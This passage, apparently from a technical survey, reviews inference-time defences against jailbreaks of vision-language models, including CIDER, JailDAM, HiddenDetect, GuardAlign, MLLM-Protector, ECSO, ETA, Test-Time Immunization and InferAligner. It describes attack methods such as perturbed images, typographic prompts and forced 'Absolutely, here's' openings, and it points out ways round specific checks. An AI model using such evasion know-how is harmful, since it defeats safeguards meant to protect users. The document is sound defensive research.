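Xu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 95% of clean images would pass, using 40 harmful requests paired with five perturbed images and five ordinary photographs. The main test used 800 pairs, made from 160 harmful requests and perturbed images from the same published attack. CIDER detected 79.7% of these pairs, and 93.9% of 800 pairs made with a different optimisation attack. With CIDER in place, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. CIDER evidently missed mainly weak attacks, since about 12% of all attempts would still have succeeded on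 LLaVA if the missed attacks had been a random sample.

CIDER adds only about one second per input, but it cut MM-Vet scores by roughly 30%, far more than one would expect from a threshold that passes 95% of clean images. The calibration may explain the gap. It used clean photographs unrelated to the harmful requests, so denoising had little image-text similarity to remove. An MM-Vet question is about its image, and denoising can erase the details that connect them. When Xu and colleagues passed the denoised image to the VLM instead of refusing, usefulness hardly changed, but much of the protection disappeared.

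*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* later tested CIDER on the attack that had supplied CIDER's original test images. Its AUROC was 0.84 for attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, but 0.43 for CogVLM and 0.35 for LLaVA. On the last two, CIDER tended to score harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks, which would happen if the harmless questions closely matched their images.

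Xu and colleagues designed CIDER only for images with optimised pixels and don't claim that it stops written requests or case D. With CIDER in place, the model might still read the museum label in case C reasonably well, since MM-Vet scores for reading text fell very little.

### JailDAM: a memory of unsafe concepts

*JailDAM* describes a detector that needs a written policy but no labelled attacks. GPT-4o expands each forbidden category into about 40 short concepts, such as "phishing attempts" under privacy. CLIP turns each concept into a vector, and these vectors form the detector's memory.

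For a new input, CLIP encodes the text and the image separately. The system compares each with the memory,

z = softmax(e · Pᵀ / √d),

where e is the vector of the text or image, P the table of concept vectors and d their length. It joins the two results into one list of similarities. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, has learned to restore such lists from safe inputs only. A large restoration error therefore means that the input relates to the unsafe concepts in an unusual way, and the system flags it.

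The system updates its memory during use. When an input triggers an update, the system subtracts a weighted average of the closest concepts from the input's vector and overwrites the least-used concept with the remainder. *JailDAM* describes the trigger inconsistently. The method section requires a strong match with a stored concept, but the overview requires a weak one.

The AUROC was 0.955 on 528 structure-based attacks and 218 harmless inputs from MM-Vet, compared with 0.851 for the best competing method. Updating the memory improved the score by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the attack collection. Training took 15 minutes, and detection was about 60 times faster than with the next-fastest method.

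About 71% of those test inputs were attacks, so attacks supplied much of the material for the updates. In ordinary use, most of it would come from harmless inputs, which could gradually push out the concepts that the operator wanted to keep. An attacker could also send inputs designed to overwrite them. The harmless inputs all come from one benchmark and look quite different from the attacks, many of which are pictures of printed text. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising the format. *JailDAM* does not test inputs like the museum label, which combines printed text with an alarming word.

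### Reading the VLM's own activations

The VLM itself may notice that a request is harmful and then answer it anyway. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, try to catch this by reading activations as the VLM processes the input, without altering them. Their detector works in four steps:

1. They collect words that the VLM favours when it refuses, such as "sorry", and mark them in a vector r with one entry for each word in the vocabulary.
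2. At each layer l, they take the activation at the last position of the input and convert it into scores h_l for every word in the vocabulary. The strength of the refusal signal is F_l = cos(h_l, r).
3. Using six safe and six unsafe examples, they find the range of layers where this signal separates the two groups better than it does in the final layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B the range is layers 16 to 29.
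4. For a new input, they add up the signal over those layers and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

Jiang and colleagues found that the signal usually rises in the middle layers and weakens towards the end. It peaks later with image attacks, and attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. This supports the premise that the VLM partly detects the harm before it complies.

The detector's AUROC for LLaVA-1.6-7B was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep images. On XSTest, whose harmless questions sound alarming, it was 0.868 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.762 for Qwen-VL. In a separate comparison on FigStep images, using a chosen range of layers instead of all layers raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.83. The unsafe examples used to choose that range include prompts in the formats of both MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, so these attacks weren't entirely new to the detector.

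Other groups got weaker results. With the same LLaVA model, *JailDAM* reports 0.83 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.58 on FigStep. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* reports 0.99 for perturbed images on LLaVA but 0.45 for MML, an attack that encodes the request. The VLM may not yet have identified an encoded request as harmful when it finishes processing the input. HiddenDetect's own comparisons are also odd, because they give CIDER a different score for each VLM even though CIDER, as published, does not use the VLM.

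The list of refusal words could cause a false alarm in case C because it includes "warning", "dangerous" and "deadly", which a VLM might well be about to write when translating a poster about overdoses. Case D may go undetected, since a VLM that doesn't connect the knife with the question has no refusal signal to detect.

Learning to Detect (LoD), the detector that *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* proposes, learns its signal from examples instead of a word list. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe,

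p_l = sigmoid(w_l · e_l + b_l),

where e_l is the activation. The classifiers train on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, none of them jailbreaks. An autoencoder then learns how the probabilities p_l normally vary across layers, using 320 safe inputs, and a poor restoration counts as a sign of attack. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 against all five attacks on all three VLMs.

Such scores are remarkable for a detector that never saw a jailbreak in training, but its training examples are easy to tell apart. The unsafe inputs are blunt requests for help with crimes, and the safe ones are short questions about objects in pictures. A classifier could separate these by the kind of question without learning much about harm. Harmless requests about weapons, such as a museum label or a safety question, would be a better test.

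### GuardAlign: masking unsafe regions and keeping a safety prefix active

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu et al., ICLR 2026) combines detection with a change to the VLM's attention. It targets two weaknesses in earlier defences. A single CLIP score for a crowded image can miss a small harmful detail. Also, when an added safety instruction makes a VLM begin with a refusal, the VLM sometimes continues with "However" and answers the request.

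The first part of GuardAlign divides the image into patches and compares them with eight categories of unsafe content, each represented by ten questions. CLIP encodes patch m as x_m and question n as z_n. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to match the patches to the questions. For each category, it chooses amounts T(m, n) that minimise

Σ T(m, n) · [1 − cos(x_m, z_n)],

subject to each patch m sending out its weight a_m and each question n receiving its weight b_n. Matching similar items costs little. The score of a patch is its share of the total cost, summed over the categories, and GuardAlign blacks out every patch with a score of 0.42 or less. The VLM sees only the masked image.

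Two details of the published formulas don't work as described. Zhu and colleagues say patches that clearly match one category get more weight, but their formula gives more weight to ambiguous patches. A patch's score for a category, where lower means more dangerous, also depends on the patch's weight. Suppose one patch has weight 0.05 and an average cost of 0.8, and another has weight 0.2 and an average cost of 0.7. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.14, so the first looks more dangerous although the second is closer to the unsafe questions. Dividing each score by the patch's weight would correct this, and the actual code may do so.

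The proof that optimal transport makes no more errors than plain cosine similarity is also incomplete. It covers only one patch, for which there is only one possible matching, so the method reduces to a weighted average of cosines. That average does better if the larger weights fall on the more informative questions, and the proof assumes that they do. The experimental evidence is better, with the scores of safe and unsafe patches having a KL divergence of 12.49 under optimal transport and 1.12 under cosine similarity.

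The second part adds a safety prefix that asks for a harmless, ethical, legal and responsible answer. In a VLM's attention mechanism, each position has a query vector and each position it can draw on has a key vector. Their dot product s, divided by √d, gives a score z that determines how much information flows between them. In the middle layers, when a word of the user's request draws on a word of the prefix and s is positive, GuardAlign changes the score to

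z′ = z(1 + γs),

where γ sets the strength. The representation of the request then carries more of the safety instruction, which should still influence the answer many words later. This step needs access to the VLM's internal computation, whereas the masking doesn't.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by a guard model. ETA is an earlier defence that also checks images with CLIP and adds a safety prefix.

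| Defence | SPA-VL | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Perturbed image with altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.04 | 40.46 | 58.60 | 97.50 |
| ECSO | 23.40 | 15.89 | 37.40 | 95.00 |
| ETA | 16.98 | 15.83 | 7.80 | 22.50 |
| GuardAlign | 10.31 | 9.65 | 3.40 | 15.00 |

Zhu and colleagues report that GuardAlign reduces unsafe answers by up to 39% on SPA-VL. This matches the relative fall from ETA's unsafe-answer rate of 16.98% to GuardAlign's 10.31%. Compared with the undefended model, the reduction is 78%. The SPA-VL test has 265 harmful questions, so ETA's rate corresponds to 45 unsafe answers and GuardAlign's to 27.3. Averaging over repeated runs would explain the fractional count.

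With GuardAlign, accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary questions about images, rose from 78.51% to 79.21%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because masking removes distracting material. The gain is small, but there is no sign of damage to ordinary use. GuardAlign also added little time, taking 42 minutes on SPA-VL compared with 37 for the undefended model and 150 for ETA.

Most of the protection seems to come from the masking. With the prefix and the attention change but no masking, 32.12% of answers on SPA-VL were unsafe. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for the prefix without the attention change, so it is unclear how much that change helps. Varying γ between 1.05 and 1.25 changed the unsafe rate by only about 0.3 points.

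Masking also creates a failure in case C that a count of refusals would miss. If GuardAlign blacks out the word *bomb* on a museum label, the VLM may give an incomplete translation instead of refusing. One of the eight categories is political content, so GuardAlign could also mask parts of a campaign poster. In case D, GuardAlign might hide the bloodstained knife, but it would do so whatever the user asked, because the masking step does not use the question.

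Zhu and colleagues also tested attacks that spread harmful material over many patches or hide it in fine textures. These raised the undefended model's unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench to between 69% and 90%. With GuardAlign, the rate was between 2.15% and 3.65%, which is lower than the 9.65% it had on the ordinary version of the benchmark. Attacks that do worse than unmodified inputs haven't adapted successfully to the defence, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

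Only the masking can be applied to closed models. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety score on SPA-VL from 7.36 to 7.41 and GPT-4V's from 7.02 to 7.23, both on a ten-point scale.

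## Checking the answer and rewriting it

A detector that examines only the input has to predict how the VLM will respond. Once the VLM has answered, a defence can examine the answer itself (operation O). Methods that do this are based on the premise that recognising or repairing a harmful answer is easier than building a model that never produces one.

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether VLMs can recognise unsafe answers. Five VLMs classified 1,000 answers written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them safe and half unsafe. LLaVA itself classified 95.0% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 75.6% when it saw only the image and the question. All five models did better when they saw the answer, presumably because a written answer makes explicit the harm that an image only hints at.

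The test was easy, though. The safe answers came from ordinary conversations about pictures and the unsafe ones from attack collections, so a model could do well just by recognising dangerous topics. Safe answers to alarming questions, as in case C, would have been harder to classify.

A defence that finds a harmful answer has three options:

- Blocking replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.
- Rewriting passes the answer to a detoxifier, a separate model that turns it into a harmless one.
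- Answering again discards the answer and has the VLM produce another under safer conditions, for instance without the image.

Blocking a harmful answer requires only a good detector. Rewriting the answer or generating a new one can give the user something more helpful, but this can fail even when the detector works, because the new answer may also be harmful.

### MLLM-Protector: a detector and a detoxifier

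After their perplexity and fine-tuning tests, Pi and colleagues built MLLM-Protector, which adds two language models to the VLM. The detector is a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a score for every possible next word. It receives only the answer. If it detects harm, the detoxifier, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, uses the typed question and the harmful answer, but not the image, to write a replacement.

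The training data has three sources. About 300,000 samples came from SafeRLHF, a text dataset of harmful questions with labelled answers. Pi and colleagues also used ChatGPT to write Safe-Harm-10K, a set of about 10,000 questions on hate speech, physical harm, malware, pornography, fraud and privacy, each with an acceptable answer and a harmful one. They also added 50,000 ordinary LLaVA conversations, labelled harmless, to train the detector.

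Let φ(a) be the detector's estimate of the probability that answer a is harmless, and let h be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. With N questions and two answers to each, the detector minimises

L_detector = −(1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{2N} [h_i log φ(a_i) + (1 − h_i) log(1 − φ(a_i))].

If the detector assigns a φ of 0.9 to a harmless answer, that answer adds only 0.105 to the sum. A harmful answer with the same φ adds 2.303, so training pushes its φ down.

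The detoxifier learns to predict the acceptable answer a⁺ one token at a time, given the question q and the harmful answer a⁻:

L_detoxifier = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t log p(a⁺_{i,t} | a⁺_{i,<t}, a⁻_i, q_i).

(The version above conditions on the earlier tokens of a⁺, as is usual when training such a model, whereas the published formula conditions on the detoxifier's own corrected text.) Training on eight A40 GPUs took about one hour for the detector and three for the detoxifier.

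The table shows the ASR of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA-7B, without and with MLLM-Protector.

| Topic | Key phrase as an image of text (%) | Picture and key phrase combined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 79.38 → 2.06 | 77.32 → 0.00 |
| Hate speech | 39.88 → 0.00 | 47.85 → 3.07 |
| Malware | 65.91 → 6.82 | 70.45 → 9.09 |
| Fraud | 72.73 → 4.55 | 66.88 → 7.79 |
| Pornography | 53.21 → 7.34 | 53.21 → 42.20 |
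| Privacy violation | 55.40 → 19.42 | 51.08 → 16.55 |
| Average | 61.09 → 6.70 | 61.13 → 13.12 |

Pornography accounts for more than half of the attacks that still succeed on the combined images. The topic alone can't explain this, because the defence stopped most pornography attacks that used only the written phrase. LLaVA may describe a generated picture in words that a detector without access to the picture classifies as harmless. On LLaVA-13B, the success rate of pornography attacks on combined images fell further, from 46.79% to 23.85%.

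On FigStep, the average attack success rate fell from 79.33% to 6.33% for LLaVA-7B and from 81.00% to 9.67% for LLaVA-13B. Performance on ordinary tasks declined little. LLaVA-7B's score fell from 62.0 to 60.8 on GQA and rose from 30.5 to 30.9 on MM-Vet.

Those scores are better than one would expect from the detector's own accuracy. On a validation set of image conversations and Safe-Harm-10K answers, it recognised 99.86% of harmful answers but only 84.94% of harmless ones, wrongly flagging the other 15%. If 1% of a VLM's answers were harmful, only about 6% of the detector's alarms would be correct, and JailGuard has much the same problem.

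Three explanations could reconcile these results. GQA answers are only a word or two long, so they may rarely trigger the detector. The detoxifier may leave a harmless answer largely intact. Or many of the false alarms may have been Safe-Harm-10K refusals, which often name the crime they decline to help with, and the user loses nothing when one refusal replaces another. Pi and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct, so an operator would have to measure false alarms on real answers.

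The detector missed 18% of harmful answers on SafeRLHF, and a larger model barely helped. A 7-billion-parameter detector averaged 85.05% accuracy, compared with 84.93% for the 3-billion one and 82.25% for GPT-2, with only 0.12 billion. Pi and colleagues take this as a sign that recognising harmful answers is easy enough for a small model, but an easy task should allow accuracy well above 85%. Accuracy may level off because the answer alone doesn't always contain enough information.

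In case D, the extreme example, the VLM might recommend cold water and an enzyme cleaner for both the wine stain and the bloodstained knife. A detector that reads only the answer must classify both cases the same way, so it will misclassify one. Neither more training nor a detoxifier that never receives the image can fix this.

The detector is better suited to case A, because a VLM that complies with a written request for help with a crime will usually produce an openly harmful answer. In case B, the perturbed pixels can't affect the detector directly because its only input is text. In case C, the detector receives the translation of a label about a bomb without the museum context, which makes a false alarm more likely.

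The detoxifier is also closer to blocking than its name suggests. The prompts that Pi and colleagues gave ChatGPT to produce Safe-Harm-10K include twelve examples of acceptable answers, all of them refusals and most with a reason. A model trained on such answers will mostly learn to explain why it can't help.

### ECSO: answering again without the image

ECSO (short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On") needs no extra model and no training. For an image v and a question x, it has four steps:

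1. The VLM answers normally.
2. The VLM receives the image, the question and its own answer, and says yes or no to whether the answer is "harmful, unsafe and unethical". If it says no, the user gets the answer.
3. If it says yes, the VLM writes a caption c of the image with the question in view.
4. The VLM answers x again from c alone, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

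ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.8% to 86.4% on combined images from eight MM-SafetyBench topics. (The paper gives the undefended average as 32.1%, but its figures for the eight topics average 48.8%, which matches its stated gain of 37.6 points.) Pornography improved least, from 69.7% to 76.2%. MLLM-Protector also did poorly on this topic with combined images.

Gou and colleagues left the benchmark's other five topics, such as legal and financial advice, out of their main results. Every model they tested gave acceptable answers on these topics less than 15% of the time on average, even without images. Removing an image can restore a refusal only if the underlying language model would have refused without the image.

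ECSO also assumes that the VLM judges its own answers reliably. The 95.0% accuracy described above supports this for LLaVA, but the other four VLMs were judging LLaVA's answers, not their own, and one of them, InternLM-XComposer, got only 86.9% right. An attacker could also try to optimise an image so that the VLM complies and then answers "no" when asked whether its response is harmful. Gou and colleagues found that ordinary images made little difference to these verdicts, so leaving the image out of step 2 might be a reasonable precaution, although it would remove the context needed in case D.

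Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) show in *ETA* that a defence can detect harmful answers and still fail to replace them with safe ones. They combined an image of optimised noise with harmful requests that ended in an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". With ECSO, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave unsafe answers 95.0% of the time, hardly less than without a defence. When they kept ECSO's self-check but replaced its method of answering again with their own, the rate fell to 25.0%. The self-check must therefore have caught about three quarters of the harmful answers, but ECSO's second answers were usually still unsafe.

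The added instruction explains why. With typed requests and no image, it made LLaVA answer unsafely 98.85% of the time, and ECSO reduced this only to 90.19%. ECSO discards the image but keeps the typed question, including any attack in it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how ECSO handles perturbed images alone. ECSO did considerably better in the test by Zhang and colleagues that combined perturbed images with harmful examples.

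The remaining assumption is that a caption leaves out whatever makes the image dangerous but keeps what the user needs. In case A, the caption keeps the attack but repeats the harmful phrase in plain words, which the language model can then refuse. In case B, the VLM writes the caption from the perturbed image, so the perturbation could affect the caption too.

On VLSafe, which pairs typed harmful requests with harmless photographs, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers by 71.3 points, to 91.8%. Gou and colleagues argue that removing the image is the key step, but the share was still 85.6% when they restored the image alongside the caption. Most of the gain on these attacks therefore came from other parts of the procedure, such as the caption and the safety instruction. Restoring the image reduced safety more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

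LLaVA's language model seems to have retained its earlier safety training fairly well after visual training. Using the original chat model in step 4 instead of LLaVA's fine-tuned version raised the share of harmless answers on VLSafe only from 91.8% to 93.3%. The same change raised InternLM-XComposer's share from 81.6% to 89.0%, which suggests that its language model had lost more of its safety training.

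The caption keeps more useful content when the VLM writes it for the user's question. In one example, a user asks about the positions of two elephants. A caption written for that question includes their positions, but a general caption omits them and the VLM then answers wrongly. On MMBench, ShareGPT4V scored 66.5 without a defence, 66.1 with ECSO and 65.8 with general captions. These differences are small because the self-check rarely flagged a harmless answer. Its false-alarm rate on MM-Vet ranged from zero for InternLM-XComposer to 4.59% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

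Answering again also reduces the harm from false alarms. If ECSO wrongly flags the translation of the museum label, the caption can still include the label's text, which the VLM can then translate. When Gou and colleagues replaced steps 3 and 4 with a fixed refusal, LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell from 30.6 to 30.0.

In case D, ECSO at least has the necessary information, because the self-check includes the image, the question and the answer. But the VLM must connect the knife with the request to clean it. If it missed the connection while answering, it may well miss it again while checking.

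### ETA: two checks and a choice of sentences

ETA ("Evaluating Then Aligning") uses separate models as judges. Its image check uses CLIP to compare the image with a sentence that lists unsafe kinds of content, such as violence and pornography. The check flags the image if the cosine similarity is at least 0.16.

The answer check uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers by how well they match human preferences. This model receives a general request for a safe response and a list of what should score high or low, instead of the user's question. If it received the user's question and that question looked innocent, a refusal might score worse than a harmful answer. The check flags answers that score 0.06 or less.

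ETA intervenes only if both checks flag a problem. The table shows Ding and colleagues' results with other rules on LLaVA-1.5-7B. TextVQA consists of harmless questions about text in images.

| When ETA intervenes | Unsafe answers on SPA-VL (%) | Accuracy on TextVQA (%) | Misjudged harmless inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 46.04 | 58.20 | – |
| The image check raises a flag | 12.45 | 55.52 | 4.44 |
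| The answer check raises a flag | 13.21 | 57.57 | 1.76 |
| Either check raises a flag | 11.70 | 55.11 | 5.98 |
| Both checks raise a flag | 16.98 | 58.15 | 0.34 |

Requiring both flags makes false alarms rare, which helps with case C. In one of the paper's examples, a user shows a picture of a car used as a weapon and asks how to prevent such crimes. The image looks dangerous but the answer is harmless, so ETA returns the answer unchanged.

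The same rule makes attacks easier, because an attacker needs to get past only one check. If a typed harmful request comes with a harmless photograph, the photograph should pass the image check, and ETA would then return the answer however low the reward model scored it. Adding a harmless photograph could therefore make the system less safe than sending no image, because Ding and colleagues use the answer check alone when there is no image. On typed requests with the "Absolutely" instruction, this reduced unsafe answers from 98.85% to 2.31%.

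This also limits what the noise-image test shows about case B. ETA stopped most of those attacks, so the noise must usually have triggered the image check, but an ordinary-looking photograph with small perturbations may not trigger it.

Case D can also get through. The bloodstained knife might trigger the image check, but the reward model receives only ordinary cleaning advice, without the image or the question.

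When both checks raise a flag, ETA makes the VLM begin a new answer with "As an AI assistant,". It then builds the answer one sentence at a time. For sentence i, the VLM produces five candidates, and ETA keeps the candidate O_i with the highest score

S(O_i) = α_i · max(cos(v, t_i), 0) + R(O_1 … O_i),

where v and t_i are CLIP's vectors for the image and the candidate sentence, and R is the reward model's score for the whole answer so far. The first term rewards relevance to the image. Its weight α_i is zero for the first sentence and 1/i afterwards, so safety matters relatively more as the answer gets longer.

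In an invented example, one candidate for the second sentence has a similarity of 0.30 to the image and a reward of 0.05, while another has 0.20 and 0.12. With α = ½, the scores are 0.20 and 0.22, so ETA picks the second candidate, which is safer. With α = 1, it would pick the first.

The fixed opening and the choice of sentences are both necessary. On SPA-VL, 30.94% of answers were unsafe with the fixed opening alone, often because of the "However" continuations that GuardAlign also targets, and 32.08% were unsafe with sentence choice alone. Using both lowered the rate to 16.98%. Removing the relevance term barely changed the unsafe rate (16.60%) but lowered GPT-4's rating of the answers from 8.50 to 8.38 out of ten.

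ETA also helps VLMs with stronger safety training. For Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, it reduced unsafe answers on FigStep from 41.6% to 8.2%. But it doesn't always beat ECSO. On FigStep with LLaVA-1.5-13B, 22.6% of answers were unsafe with ETA, compared with 15.0% with ECSO.

Two details of the evaluation favour ETA. It prompts the reward model to give high scores to answers of a single word, number or phrase, which most of the tests of ordinary ability require. This protects ETA's results on those tests, but it would also give a one-word harmful answer a high score. Ding and colleagues report a second set of success rates based on refusal phrases, and their list includes "as an ai". Every answer that ETA rewrites begins with those words, so it counts as a refusal whatever follows. The unsafe rates quoted above come from a guard model and don't have this problem.

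### Asking "Are you sure?"

In self-moderation, described in the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, a VLM repeatedly checks its own answer for leaked private information and revises it, using no other model. Researchers tested the method on the VLM IDEFICS, which prompted itself with "Are you sure?" after each revision, for a set number of rounds.

Asking the VLM whether it is sure adds no new information, so it helps only if the VLM could already have noticed the problem. In an attack from the same research, the model had instructions to protect the privacy of Japanese citizens, and the attacker wrote "Citizenship: United States" on a photograph of a Japanese man. The VLM accepted the label and gave details about him. The false label would still be in the image when the VLM checked its answer. ECSO's step 4 removes the image, but this wouldn't help if the caption repeated the label.

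### Test-Time Immunization: a defence that changes during use

The methods so far treat each attack as if it were the first. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Immunization*, use each detected attack to train the model against later ones:

1. The VLM answers normally. The system then appends a special token, which it has learned in advance, to the end of the conversation.
2. A small classifier reads the activation at that token in a middle layer and decides whether the answer is harmful.
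3. If it is, the system stores the user's input together with a refusal. It then trains the VLM on such pairs, mixed with ordinary questions and answers so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
4. It also trains the token and the classifier on the new example.

The special token works better than the last word of the answer, whose activation mainly serves to predict the next word. In a test with a text attack on Llama 2, the token raised the detection rate from 77.4% to 98.9%. Step 3 trains only the last 15 layers of the VLM, which come after the layer that the classifier reads, so the training does not disturb the detector.

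Test-Time Immunization cut the attack success rate (ASR) of FigStep on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 from 100% to 1.4%, and no attack succeeded in the second half of the test. On MM-SafetyBench, the ASR fell from 99.8% to 1.0%, while refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.2% to 2.3%. With AdaShield's fixed prompt, the ASR was 7.0% and the model refused 14.0% of harmless questions. Yu and colleagues counted every answer that didn't open with a standard refusal as a successful attack, which probably inflates the undefended rates.

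The system needed fewer than ten FigStep attacks to learn to refuse the rest, but these attacks all use the same typed instruction, and the VLM may have learned to refuse that instruction. This would explain why the ASR on MM-SafetyBench was still 84.3% after training on FigStep alone. In the other direction, training on MM-SafetyBench reduced the ASR on FigStep to zero. A harmless list in FigStep's format would be a good test of over-refusal, but the harmless questions in the experiment came from ordinary LLaVA conversations.

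As published, the algorithm also returns the original answer even when the classifier has flagged it, so the first few attackers get what they asked for and only later ones are refused. An operator could easily block flagged answers as well.

An inference-time defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, and Test-Time Immunization does so only in a narrow sense. It uses LoRA, which stores changes to a weight matrix W as a separate product of two small matrices, B and A. Each affected layer then computes with W + BA, but W itself stays intact, and the operator can delete BA to recover the old model.

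In practice, though, training on refusals changes the VLM between one question and the next, so this is safety fine-tuning in small steps during use. Only the detector, with its updates switched off, clearly fits the definition of an inference-time defence.

To train the VLM while it is in use, the operator needs access to its weights and enough computing power, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring an inference-time defence. Because the VLM keeps changing, a safety test describes the system only at the time of the test. One user's inputs also affect the answers that others receive. An attacker might exploit this by sending many harmful requests in the format of a museum label, so that the VLM learns to refuse harmless labels too. JailDAM's changing memory carries a similar risk, but JailDAM does not change the VLM itself.

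### Delay, streaming and user experience

The extra work depends heavily on whether the defence flags the answer.

| Method | If the answer passes | If the defence flags it | What the user then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-Protector | one pass of a 3-billion-parameter model | a 7-billion-parameter model writes a replacement | usually a refusal with a reason |
| ECSO | a yes-or-no answer from the VLM | a caption and a second answer | an answer based on the caption, or a refusal |
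| ETA | CLIP and one pass of an 8-billion-parameter model | five candidates for every sentence | a new answer, often with safer advice |
| Self-moderation | a check by the VLM | a revision and another check in each round | the last revision |
| Test-Time Immunization | one extra token and a small classifier | a short round of training | the original answer, as published |

Ding and colleagues timed ETA and ECSO only on harmless questions. On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 0.23 seconds per answer without a defence, 0.28 with ETA and 0.48 with ECSO. MMBench answers are very short, so ECSO's yes-or-no check can take about as long as the answer. The relative delay should be much smaller for long answers. ETA becomes slow on attacks, taking about four times as long as the undefended model on SPA-VL's harmful questions in the *GuardAlign* comparison.

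Yu and colleagues timed Test-Time Immunization on Llama 2 using text inputs, half of which were attacks. The average time per input fell from 7.18 seconds to 5.49, including 0.67 seconds of training, because refusals are shorter than harmful answers. That saving would mostly disappear if attacks were rare. The detector alone added 0.03 seconds.

These timings leave out a delay that users would notice more. Chat services usually stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it, but a defence that checks the complete answer has to withhold it until the model finishes. If an answer takes seven seconds to generate, a user who would otherwise start reading almost immediately might wait all seven, even if the check itself takes 0.03 seconds. If the operator streams the answer anyway and withdraws it later, the user may already have read the harmful part.

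Checking after every sentence would be a compromise. The special token in Test-Time Immunization needs little enough extra computation for this because it reuses what was already computed for the answer. But its classifier and MLLM-Protector's detector were both trained on complete answers and might do worse on partial ones. An answer that turns harmful only after "However" would also pass the early checks. ETA chooses its replacement one sentence at a time, so it could stream that replacement, but only after the VLM had finished the original answer and both checks had flagged it.

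Generating a new answer can give the user more than a refusal. In one of ETA's examples, a user asks LLaVA to play a notorious thief and explain how to defeat car alarms. ETA's new answer declines and gives advice on protecting a car from theft. That advice would help an honest owner who had phrased the question badly, and a fixed refusal would not include it.

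## Correcting the model's activations with a safety-aligned model or a safety direction

When a VLM answers a harmful request, its underlying language model would often refuse the same request in plain text. Activation steering tries to restore that refusal by altering the VLM's activation vectors (operation A). The correction happens during generation, so a service can still stream the answer.

To find a steering direction, researchers run two contrasting sets of prompts through a model, such as harmful and harmless requests. At a chosen layer l, they record the activation a_l at the last position of each prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The direction is the difference between the two averages,

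v_l = mean a_l(harmful) − mean a_l(harmless),

usually divided by its own length so that only the direction remains.

Each activation vector in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the activations average (4, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activation h = (2, 1) has position h · v = 2 along this direction. Adding 4v moves the activation to (4.4, 4.2), at position 6. Subtracting 2v from h instead moves it to (0.8, −0.6), at position 0, removing the component along v and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The later layers then continue from the altered vector.

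A direction's effect is harder to determine. A model may represent harmful and harmless requests differently without that difference affecting whether it refuses, in which case adding v would achieve little.

### InferAligner: directions from a safety-aligned model

*InferAligner* gets around this problem by taking its steering directions from a second model that already refuses well. It works as follows:

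1. It takes 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests, and 64 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.
2. It runs them through the target model, the one that needs protection, and computes a unit direction s_l at each layer.
3. It runs the same prompts through a safety-aligned model built on the same base model, which gives a second set of directions θ_l. For LLaVA-1.5, the aligned model is Llama-2-Chat.
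4. For each new prompt P, a gate g_l is 1 if a_l(P) · s_l + b_l > 0, and 0 otherwise.
5. At every token position in the chosen layers, it changes the activation x_l to x_l + α · g_l · θ_l.

The bias b_l is the negative of the example prompts' average position along s_l, so the gate opens for any prompt on the harmful side of that average. In the invented example, the two groups have average positions of 4 and −1, so b is −1.5. The new prompt at position 2 scores 0.5 and opens the gate. In practice, the gate from the most accurate layer can be used for all layers. The correction was applied with strength α = 4 in layers 12 to 23 of the 7-billion-parameter models and layers 16 to 31 of the 13-billion-parameter models.

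The LLaVA test of InferAligner used MM-Harmful Bench, a set of 100 harmful instructions that each require both the image and the text. LLaVA had a high attack success rate (ASR) without a defence, but with InferAligner it refused all 100 instructions and usually gave a reason. Response time hardly changed. GPT-4V judged the answers, and in an earlier trial it had agreed with human labels on all 40 answers. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true ASR could still be about 3%.

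InferAligner also left accuracy unchanged to the decimal on Llama 2 models fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. The questions were plainly harmless, so the gate may never have opened, which would explain the result. This is therefore weak evidence about case C, the museum label about a bomb. The gate's harmful and harmless examples also differ in form, because one set consists of instructions and the other of questions.

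An ablation on the text models supports using a second model. Adding the target's own directions didn't reduce its ASR, while subtracting them reduced it but made the answers vague or irrelevant. Adding Llama-2-Chat's directions produced clear refusals, and subtracting them made the answers more harmful, as expected if these directions control refusal.

If no aligned model is available, InferAligner can return a fixed refusal whenever the gate opens, which the paper reports is about as effective as steering. Most of the protection must therefore come from the gate, with the steering mainly adding a reason for the refusal. An operator with a good gate could treat the system as a detector.

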